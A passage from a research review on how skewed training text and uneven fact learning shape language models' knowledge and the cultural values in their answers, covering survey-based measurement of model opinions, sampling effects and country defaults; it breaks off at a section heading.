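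Models can also extend a pattern too far. After training on symmetric relations such as marriage, a full-sized BERT treated almost every relation as symmetric. It did so in 85% of tests even when the training data included many relations that were not symmetric. A model might similarly attribute a region's inheritance customs to a village in that region whose customs differ.

### Stability over time

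Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, tested whether models learn a fact better if the web states it consistently from year to year. They used eight models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 test questions, they measured each model's loss, meaning how poorly it predicted the text of the question and its correct answer, then divided the standard deviation of the eight losses by their mean. A higher score means that predictions depended more on the year of the training text.

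The researchers then followed six other models through pre-training. At first, they did about equally well on stable and variable items. By the end, the models did better on the variable ones in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. After the researchers controlled for several measures of difficulty, the advantage fell to 1.4 points and appeared in only 22 of the 36 comparisons.

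This is evidence against a large benefit from stability, but we can learn little from it about facts that change. The variable items included the fact that a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it hits the surface of a planet, which was true in every year. The score measures variation in the models' predictions, not in how often a fact appears on the web. If a country changes its prime minister, web pages from different years will name different people, and a model that matches how often each name appears will divide its probability between them. Su and colleagues did not test this case.

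### Whether facts carry over between languages

If a model's training text mentions a fact 100 times in English and never in Greek, the model may or may not be able to give that fact when asked in Greek. English dominates the web text in most corpora, so much of what models could tell speakers of other languages depends on whether they can transfer facts learned in English.

Liu and colleagues found that the transfer of facts between languages was limited in the Olmo model, whose training text was mostly English. When the model recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too, but it often failed in other languages on facts that it recalled in English. Recall in Arabic, Japanese and Korean stopped improving very early in pre-training, while recall in French, Spanish and Catalan kept improving. Languages that use the Latin alphabet share many names and word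 fragments with English, which probably helps. A similar writing system also seemed to help in the experiment with Chinese state media.

To find likely cases of transfer, Liu and colleagues looked for facts that the model recalled in a language even though their frequency was below that language's cutoff. They found 384 in Catalan and 209 in Arabic, but only 7 in English. The model's internal representations of these questions were closer to their English equivalents than were its representations of equally uncommon questions that it got wrong. But not all of these facts are rare, because the cutoffs were as high as 2,506 documents for Catalan and 3,485 for Arabic. Many concern continents or religions, where a model has few answers to choose from and may guess correctly.

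Translated text can help a model retrieve a fact, apparently because it provides another wording. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, adding French translations of the biographies raised accuracy from 9.7% to about 40%. Models may not need direct translations to connect languages. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Shao and colleagues in which removing documents that contained the same text in two languages made models worse at translation but left their ability to answer questions across languages largely intact. Still, Liu and colleagues' results suggest that many individual facts fail to carry over between languages.

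### Two facts with 100 mentions each

Suppose 100 web pages state in their own words that one museum opened in 1923, and another 100 copy the same press-release paragraph saying that a second museum opened in 1931. Each cause gives a different reason to expect a language model to learn the two dates equally or unequally well.

| Cause | 100 paraphrases | 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Equal | Equal, if all the copies remain in the corpus |
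| Direction | Some pages probably give the year first, so the model can answer in both directions | The model can answer only in the order of the press release |
| Wording | The model can answer from the museum's name | The model may need the surrounding text as a cue |
| Better-known neighbour | Varied contexts help to distinguish the museum from a famous one | A question worded differently may bring up the famous museum's date |
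| Fit with other facts | Depends on whether nearby museums opened at similar times | The same |
| Stability over time | Little effect either way | Little effect either way |
| Language | Helped if some pages are in other languages | No help |

Developers usually delete duplicate text before training, so the second museum might have only one mention left. If all 100 copies remain, most of these causes either favour the first museum or make no difference.

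How much paraphrasing helps is harder to predict. Allen-Zhu and Li's figures of 96.6% and 9.7% come from models trained only on biographies. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with Olmo models, identical copies worked about as well as paraphrases by the end, but the test was to predict the right words in a sentence, which is easier than answering a question from a name alone. A gap much smaller than 87 points therefore seems likely for a large model.

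### An experiment to separate the causes

In ordinary text, these causes occur together. A famous museum is mentioned more often than an obscure one, in more wordings and languages, and has fewer better-known rivals. Comparing the facts a trained model has learned with those it has not therefore cannot fully separate the causes.

Researchers could separate these causes by inserting invented facts into an ordinary corpus and training a model on it from scratch. Every fact would have 100 mentions, but the facts would differ in five ways: worded one way or many, stated in one order or both, with or without a famous neighbour, fitting a pattern or breaking it, and mentioned close together in training or spread out. This gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. With 200 facts in each and 100 tokens per mention, the inserted text would total 64 million tokens, or 0.06% of a corpus of 100 billion. Researchers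 could also insert another set of facts in one language and test the model on them in another.

To distinguish storage from recall, the tests would need to have the model complete the original passages and answer direct and reversed questions, as Calderon and colleagues' tests did. Repeating the design with 10 and 1,000 mentions per fact would make it possible to express each cause's effect as an equivalent change in frequency. If 10 paraphrases worked as well as 100 identical copies, varied wording would be worth a tenfold increase in frequency.

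## Whether models' answers match the values people report

Skewed text and uneven learning can explain a mismatch between models' answers and the values people report only if there is such a mismatch. Most of the evidence for it comes from giving models survey questions that people have also answered. Sceptics argue that much of the difference comes from how researchers ask and score the questions.

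### How the survey method works

Researchers usually give models multiple-choice questions from Pew polls or the World Values Survey (WVS), which has covered religion, family and politics in many countries since 1981. They can estimate how a model's answers spread over the options by reading the probability it gives each option's letter, sampling many answers and counting them, or asking it to write down percentages. They then measure how far this distribution is from the distribution of answers in each country or group.

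Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced a score that later studies have adopted. For a question with N options in order, it is

score = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that the answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. The researchers average the score over all the questions. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 when all the answers are at opposite ends. They chose this distance because it takes account of order. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", the Kullback–Leibler divergence would treat a model that always answered "a fair amount" as no closer than one that always answered "not at all".

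In this invented example, a survey asks how important religion is in people's lives. The figures are percentages.

| Answer | Country A | Country B | Model | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 60 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Rather important | 20 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Not very important | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Not at all important | 10 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

To match country A, 50% of the model's answers must move from "rather" to "very", 40% from "not very" to "rather", and 10% from "not at all" to "not very". The average move is 1.0 steps, so the score is 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.67. Matching country B takes an average of only 0.2 steps, for a score of 0.93. A researcher would conclude that the model's answers resemble country B's.

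The result also depends on how researchers weight the people they compare models with. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey but leaves out the population weights to keep large countries from dominating. This changes the target population from Europeans to something more like an average of European countries.

### What the first studies found

Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 Pew questions and used it to compare nine models' answers with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models' answers were about as far from the public's as Democrats' answers are from Republicans' on climate change. Answers from models tuned with human feedback were generally further from the public's than those from base models. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, gave President Biden an approval rating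 of more than 99%.

The table shows the scores of an OpenAI base model, davinci, and of text-davinci-003 against groups with different politics.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model was slightly closer to moderates than to anyone else and hardly leaned liberal or conservative. The post-trained model was closer to liberals, although it gave conservative answers on some topics, such as religion.

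Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the WVS and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. They found that a model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. In *Which Humans?*, from the same year, Atari and colleagues also used the WVS but measured distance with the fixation index, which biologists use to compare populations.

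An earlier study, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), looked at a base model's writing instead. In 2021, before OpenAI had done much to tune GPT-3, the researchers had it summarise speeches, laws and philosophical works. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into an argument for controlling immigration. It preserved the values in United Nations documents better. These examples are direct evidence about the corpus, because the model had had little post-training that could have caused them. But the researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, so we can't tell from the study how often such changes occurred.

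### When random answers look like agreement

The last column of the religion example describes a model that picks options at random. It scores 0.73 against country A and 0.97 against country B, better than the first model on both. It scores higher against country B only because that country's answers are more evenly spread, but anyone who saw only the scores would think the model shared country B's views on religion.

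Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) that this accounts for many published results. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option letter. Every model favoured or avoided the letter "A" to some extent, whatever answer it stood for. When they averaged over different orders of the options to remove this bias, the base models' answers were split almost equally among the options on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Post-trained models' answers were less equally split, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

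A model has no sex or health insurance, so its answers to census questions reveal little about values. But the researchers found the same pattern with questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better models seemed to match it. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models were closest to moderates and people with low incomes, and that all models poorly matched widowed people and those over 65. Moderates and people with low incomes have the most evenly spread answers in their categories, while widowed people and those over 65 have the least evenly spread answers in theirs.

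This is a strong objection to using option letters to infer whose views a base model learned from its corpus, but it does not show that base models have no leanings. A model may be unable to express in a single letter what it would express in a paragraph, just as PaLM failed to give the colours of many objects until the prompt included examples. The objection is weaker for post-trained models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that these models' apparent shift towards liberals could also be an artefact, but Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the options.

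### Results from 66 countries

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had models write out percentages instead of option letters. They asked eight post-trained models 144 WVS questions and compared the results with surveys in 66 countries and regions from 2017 to 2022. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862.

The researchers give the most detail for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Its answers matched those of people in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) more closely than those of people in Myanmar (0.788) and Egypt (0.786). Canada was also among the six highest-scoring countries. If every question had four options, these scores would put the model's answers an average of 0.31 steps from Americans' answers and 0.64 steps from Egyptians'.

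Some countries' answers are closer to the rest of the world's than others, so any middling set of answers would match those countries better. To allow for this, the researchers also scored the average of all the countries' answers against each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did. It matched some other developed countries better than the average did, but most countries worse. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia had high raw scores, but the average matched them better than the model did.

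The amount of text in a country's language does not fully explain these results. Mongolia had one of the highest scores, and DeepSeek-R1's answers were not especially close to the values people in China report, although the model handles Chinese well. DeepSeek-R1's pattern across countries was similar to those of other models, including GPT-4. Overlapping training text or similar post-training could explain the similarity, but the study included no base models to separate the two.

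Prompting models in a country's own language usually brought their answers closer to those of people in that country. It did so in more than 82% of 240 cases, across eight models, ten countries and three kinds of prompt. With the plainest prompt, switching from English to Chinese raised the average similarity score with China from 0.812 to 0.837, and switching to German raised the score with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. These gains are small compared with the 0.11 gap between the United States and Egypt, and the test did not include Arabic or Burmese. Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit from Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but they tested only one model and measured the probabilities it gave to the answer options.

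Models also matched recent opinion better than older opinion. On 75 questions that the WVS had asked in three periods since 2005, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 gave answers closest to those from 2017 to 2022. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the people who provided feedback for post-training were expressing current views and because the web contains more text from recent years. The comparison covers only countries whose answers the models matched about as well as the world average did, so it may not hold for Egypt or Myanmar.

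A model that writes percentages may be estimating how some group would answer rather than giving its own answers. The Olmo results show that post-training can make a model better at estimating a group's answers but worse at giving its own. A model may estimate American opinion when an English prompt names no country, and Chinese opinion when the prompt is in Chinese. Liu and colleagues' scores are therefore good evidence about which public a model treats as the default, but weaker evidence about the values in the advice it gives.

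### How much the answers depend on the question

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined a popular online test with 62 political statements and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts meant to make the models choose a side. Without such a prompt, three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth picked one only once. In a sample of answers that chose none of the options, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

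When the researchers did force the models to choose, small changes in wording changed their answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so for 14. Each model's overall position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every wording.

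In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five larger models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed the format in ways that shouldn't affect the meaning. They either reversed the order of the scale or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. Researchers who used only one format could therefore mistake the effect of the format for a cultural difference.

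The method of choosing words can matter just as much. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put WVS questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the squared difference between their average answers and people's. By this measure, Britons differ from Americans by 0.009 and Germans from Iranians by 0.069. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning before each answer and the software sampled its words at random, it differed from Americans by 0.022, about as much as other Western populations do. When the software always took the most likely word, the same model differed from Americans by 0.188, much more than Germans differ from Iranians.

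Libovický also tested whether the models' answers to different questions correlate the way people's do. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Between countries, the correlations in people's answers differed by 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral model's correlations differed from Americans' by 1.62, even in the setup that gave the best match on individual questions. So a model can match a country's overall answers to each question without answering like a group of people from that country.

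Some of this instability is not specific to values. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites work in which formatting also caused large changes in accuracy, which isn't taken to mean that models know no facts. Overall results can also be steadier than individual answers. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the options, each model's scores across countries correlated at 0.966 or higher with its original scores. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found that reversing the options moved the average score by only about 0.03, although opposite shifts in different models could have partly cancelled out. Errors on single questions probably also cancel out across 144 questions, so a broad ranking of countries deserves more trust than a model's answer to any one question.

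### Values in written text

People rarely give assistants multiple-choice surveys, so critics of deployed models have more reason to care about what the models write. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model to express a clear opinion in a blog post, podcast or similar format. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement changed in the other direction, which suggests that the format itself affected whether the models agreed. On economic questions, about two-thirds of the changes were from a left-wing answer to a right-wing one. The written answers also varied with the wording, though slightly less than the multiple-choice answers did.

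In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) found "little evidence of explicit value bias" in ChatGPT's writing. They asked it to elaborate on statements from a standard questionnaire, such as that it is important to form one's views independently, then counted words associated with each of ten values. ChatGPT mostly wrote about the value in each statement, though it blended some of the social values. This is evidence that it can write about any of these values on request, but not that its answers match those of any population, because the researchers never let it choose which values to express. Counting words also can't distinguish praise for a value, such as tradition, from criticism of it.

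*Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude, using language models to label the values in its replies. Human reviewers judged that these labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. The values varied with the task and depended heavily on the values the user expressed, which Claude mostly supported. A single score for Claude's values would therefore hide much of what users encounter. The study cannot measure how far Claude's values differ from the public's, because no comparable record exists of how ordinary people would reply to the same requests.

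### Evidence for stable preferences

If a model's answers were mostly noise, its choices would often contradict one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* by having 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

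The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. They treat the utility as varying around a mean μ with variance σ², so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The closer the real choices are to such predictions, the more coherent the preferences. Larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x.

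Later work has reproduced this result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and these utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

Later evidence gives less support to other parts of the original claim. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar inequality when they made GPT-4o choose between saving a person from one country or another. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time, for all pairs of 11 countries. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so this was not an exact replication. The neutral answers don't explain why the forced choices followed a consistent order, since a model with no leaning should have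 chosen at random. Weak associations from training text could produce such an order, and post-training could teach a model to decline the comparison whenever it can.

Models' stated preferences are also a poor guide to their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' utilities and their actions. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Yamin and colleagues found that preferences inferred from models' actions were only moderately coherent, and Huang and colleagues found that models state nearly identical values but often act differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with its deployment setting.

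Large models therefore have consistent preferences when questions are asked in the same way, so their answers are unlikely to be mere noise. But consistency does not show that a model agrees with people, because a model could rank 500 outcomes without contradiction in an order that no society shares.

### Base models compared with assistants

Nearly all of these results come from post-trained models, so they cannot separate the effect of the training text from that of post-training. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B before post-training and after each of the three stages that turned it into Tulu 3. Each version predicted the answers of WVS respondents in 12 countries from short descriptions of the respondents. The table gives the spread of the model's answers relative to people's (1 means equal spread), the average Wasserstein distance, and the share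 of answers predicted exactly.

| Stage | Relative spread | Distance | Exact answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 0.52 | 50.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.71 | 51.2 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.64 | 0.69 | 49.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.69 | 50.6 |

The first stage of post-training halved the spread with almost no gain in accuracy, and the later stages did not restore it. A gap also opened between Western, rich and democratic countries and other countries. The base model's distributions were closer to people's than those of any post-trained model in the study, including GPT-4o. Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo.

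The base model's advantage is not evidence that it could predict which people held which views, because always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, slightly more often than the model at any stage. Some of the wide spread in its answers may be random error, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would expect. The base model also received a plain text prompt, while the others received a chat prompt, and the test used only six questions.

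### Which findings survive

The best-supported finding is that post-trained models give a narrower range of answers than people do. It appears in OpinionQA, in the Olmo results and at every stage of Tulu 3's post-training, though the Olmo and Tulu 3 comparisons each follow a single model. The finding that assistants are closer to the United States and similar countries than to places such as Egypt and Myanmar is also fairly well supported, because it holds when the answer options are reordered and does not depend on option letters. The size and cause of that gap are much less certain, since some of it may come from how evenly each country's answers are spread. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost all the cultural dimensions it measured.

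Claims about which group's opinions a base model holds are unreliable when they are based on option letters. Precise positions on a political chart are also unreliable, although the models that Röttger and colleagues tested leaned left-libertarian under every wording used in the multiple-choice test.

A better study would ask a base model and each later version of it the same questions, in several wordings, option orders and languages. It would score random answers against every country's responses as well. If random answers also scored 0.11 lower for Egypt than for the United States, a gap of that size in the model's scores would not be evidence about its values.

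The study would need written answers as well. Base models can continue the opening of a letter, a forum post or an advice column, and human judges could record the position each continuation takes. One hundred questions, with ten openings per question and 50 continuations per opening, would give 50,000 texts per model. For an open model such as Olmo, researchers could count how often each position on the same questions appears in its training text, as Ceron and colleagues did for eight policy issues. If the base model's writing matched those counts but differed from public opinion, the mismatch would be real and the corpus would be its likely source. If the mismatch appeared only in later versions of the model, post-training would be the better explanation.

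## How gaps in text and knowledge become mismatched values

A gap in the training text matters to users only if it changes an answer, which can happen in three ways. A model may have learned several views but usually give the most common one. It may never have learned a group's norms and apply norms from elsewhere instead. Or it may have learned those norms but still answer by another society's standards unless the user names the country. Researchers disagree about how often the cause is missing knowledge and how often it is this last kind of default. More training text could supply the missing knowledge, but a better prompt may be enough to change a default.

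### How sampling favours the majority view

To apply a temperature setting of T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model has learned to give answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3, the adjusted probability of A is

0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.5, this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. By convention, a temperature of 0 means the software always picks the most likely word.

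| Temperature | Answers that give A (%) | Users out of 1,000 who get B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 230 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 155 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 14 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

A model's output can exaggerate a majority view without further training, though fine-tuning can also have this effect, as the experiments with Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers found. Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely words until their probabilities reach a set total, such as 90%, and discards the rest. If the words for three views have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the first two reach 95%, so the software never outputs the third.

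In the table, a single word determines which view the answer expresses. In a longer answer, the 70% for A might be split evenly among three opening words, at about 23% each, while B has one opening word at 30%. At a temperature of 0, the model would start with B's word. Low temperatures favour the most common wording, which usually but not always expresses the most common view.

Nayeem and Rafiei found American English in 72% to 80% of corpus material, and they also tested whether it carries over to models' output. When they asked ten models for short answers in English, 66% to 79% of the answers were closer to American than British English. The similar percentages suggest that the models roughly matched their data instead of overrepresenting American English further. But American forms also made up 76% of the words that distinguish the two varieties in 21 post-training datasets, so the models'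 preference may not come only from pre-training text.

Asking for British English reduced American spelling's share of GPT-4o's answers to encyclopedic questions from 79% to 45%. The share fell by only 3 to 8 percentage points for the three smallest models. This result concerns spelling rather than values, but it suggests that a majority form can persist even when a user asks for another.

### When a model has not learned the norm

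The norms of a small or little-documented group appear in few documents, and models recall such long-tail facts less well. Badhe and colleagues point out that a model can often reduce its loss on a rare fact by predicting a common, generic continuation instead. If a model has learned nothing about a village's funerals, its best guess is the funeral custom most common in similar text. That guess is right for many villages, but the errors fall on the groups whose customs differ most from the majority's.

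In 2023, language models knew less about poor countries than rich ones. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models from that year on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. The error was the difference between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two. It averaged 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa.

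The World Bank publishes these statistics online for nearly every country, including poor ones, but other text probably repeats the figures for poor countries less often. The measure may also exaggerate the gap. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, a guess of 0.2 has an error of 0.5, even though it is only 0.1 tonnes too high. Letting one model search the web cut the difference between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02.

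Newer tests still find a gap between regions. *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and models' scores correlated with a region's GDP and human development. Moayeri and colleagues had found little correlation with total GDP, but some with output per worker. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian topics. North American topics make up 78% of its questions, so a model can do badly on Africa and still get a high overall score.

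A model's ignorance does less harm if the model admits it, but Badhe and colleagues report that models often give fluent but wrong answers to questions about rare topics instead of expressing uncertainty. If a model is asked 100 questions that it cannot answer correctly, guessing on 60 of them gives the user 60 wrong answers, while guessing on 5 and admitting ignorance on the rest gives only 5.

Gaps in a language model's knowledge are harder to flag when a user wants advice. The model can decline to give a founding year, but a user asking about a family quarrel isn't requesting a particular fact, so nothing prompts a warning that the model lacks knowledge of the local custom.

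### When the answer changes with the country named

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". The model had learned the fact but did not use it until the question named the country.

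The researchers then gave seven models questions with two possible answers, in most cases one American and one local. They compared questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with English questions that began "I live in" and the country's name. The models usually gave the local answer more often in English. The gap was at least 10 percentage points in most cases, and the largest was 68. Larger models had smaller gaps. For Gemma 2, the gap was 22 points with 27 billion parameters and 35 with 9 billion. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, closed much of the gap.

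In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" without naming a country. In 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer. Picking local answers at random would have given 26%, because some countries share the American answer. The bias is milder than these figures suggest, because in 17.5% of responses the model added the American answer to a correct local one, while in 6.5% the American answer replaced the local one.

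Experiments on facts are easier to interpret than experiments on values, because facts have correct answers. The best-known experiment on values is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave five GPT models ten questions from international values surveys and placed the answers on a map with two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. They then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. This reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of the real populations from 2.42 to 1.57, and brought the answers closer for 71% of the countries and territories.

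GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. A model that knew nothing relevant could get that close only by luck, so ignorance does not explain GPT-4o's original answers. But it did not need to know much about Jordan itself, since a rough idea of Arab countries might have been enough. Its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o probably learned at least as much about Finland as about Jordan, so a more plausible explanation than ignorance is that the prompt brought out an exaggerated picture of Finns.

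Newer models show the same mixture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the total distance between models' survey answers and those of people in six countries, with and without a prompt that named the country.

| Country | GPT-5, no country | GPT-5, country named | DeepSeek-V3.1, no country | DeepSeek-V3.1, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 83 | 52 | 98 |
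| France | 205 | 159 | 153 | 209 |
| India | 187 | 128 | 168 | 81 |
| China | 237 | 181 | 258 | 180 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | 154 | 126 |
| Japan | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |

GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers both moved towards those of India and China, but only DeepSeek's moved towards Japan's. With the prompt for Iran, GPT-5's answers changed a great deal without getting any closer to Iran's, and ended up at a distance of only 84 from China's. Better prompts don't fully solve this. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for the best wording. This could improve the average match, but it still failed for some countries.

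The results also depend on how the model is asked to use the country's name. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four recent models. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a country brought its answers only 0.007 closer to that country's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking it to play a person from there brought them 0.031 closer, and asking it to predict such a person's answer brought them 0.073 closer. Predicting also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, but made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains were largest on topics such as religion and gender roles, and small on democracy and trust in institutions.

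These gains look small partly because one answer can't match a divided population. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the majority answer is off by 0.4. Wedgwood and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how much a model should change its answer based on where a user lives. Ignorance can't fully explain the mismatch, because GPT-5.4 can predict a country's values better than it reflects them when a user mentions living there.

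Writing to a model in a country's language is a weaker cue than naming the country. In tests by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, it usually brought models' survey answers closer to local opinion, but Wedgwood and colleagues found that it moved three of their four models slightly further away. A language may be spoken in many countries, and people in much of the world use English with chatbots.

### Separating ignorance from a default

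A researcher can separate the two causes by asking the same question with no country named, with the country named, and with both the country and its norm stated. If naming the country corrects the answer, the model had learned something relevant and was following a default. If the answer becomes correct only when the prompt states the norm, the model either had not learned it or could not retrieve it.

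*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this test on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host. In Indonesia, people generally don't open a gift straight away. Two other models judged whether the advice fitted the documented norm, and human reviewers agreed with their ratings about 86% of the time. The table converts the results into the percentage of answers that fitted the norm at first and the net gain at each later step.

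| Model | No country named | Gain from naming the country | Further gain from stating the norm | Still did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 14.5 | 34.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 22.8 | 29.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 51.9 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 4.5 |

Naming the country therefore corrected about a quarter of Llama's failures, 38% of Gemma's and nearly half of Qwen's. Both causes contribute, and defaults account for a larger share of the failures in the larger models. Three models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern fits with evidence that larger models are better at recalling rare facts.

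When no country was named, the advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to 7 to 9 points. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), 60% of responses to prompts that named no country were closest to American or British culture.

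Stating the norm in the prompt gives the models the answer, so the resulting gain probably overstates how much they had failed to learn. When Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the models on advice for 67 countries, the models also improved by 4 to 8 points on eight countries left out of the training. Fine-tuning presumably helped them make better use of what they had already learned.

Models chose the right behaviour from two options more often than they recommended it in open-ended advice. Qwen chose correctly 87.3% of the time when the prompt named the country, but 74.5% of its written advice fitted the norm. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do in open-ended use. Lucky guesses could explain most of the difference, because a model that knew 75% of the norms and guessed the rest would choose correctly about 87% of the time.

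A model can also know the right norm but follow a wrong one stated in the prompt. When the prompt named the country but gave a false norm, only 16% to 43% of the advice fit the real one. The researchers then blocked Llama and Gemma from using the false statement. In cases where the models had given the right advice from the country's name alone, this restored the right answer 89% of the time for Llama and 86% for Gemma. This is strong evidence that the false statement had overridden the models' knowledge without erasing it.

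How a claim was presented mattered more than whether it was true. Qwen resisted a false claim 48% of the time when it was presented on its own, 5% when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, and 91% when the user expressed doubt about it. An assistant that searches the web could therefore replace a correct answer with a mistaken one from a travel site.

All the norms in this study come from one reference work, the *Cultural Atlas*, which describes whole countries, so a model could pass the test and still know nothing about a region or minority whose customs differ. The researchers also wrote every prompt in English and tested only models with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

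### Whether a prompted answer is a stereotype

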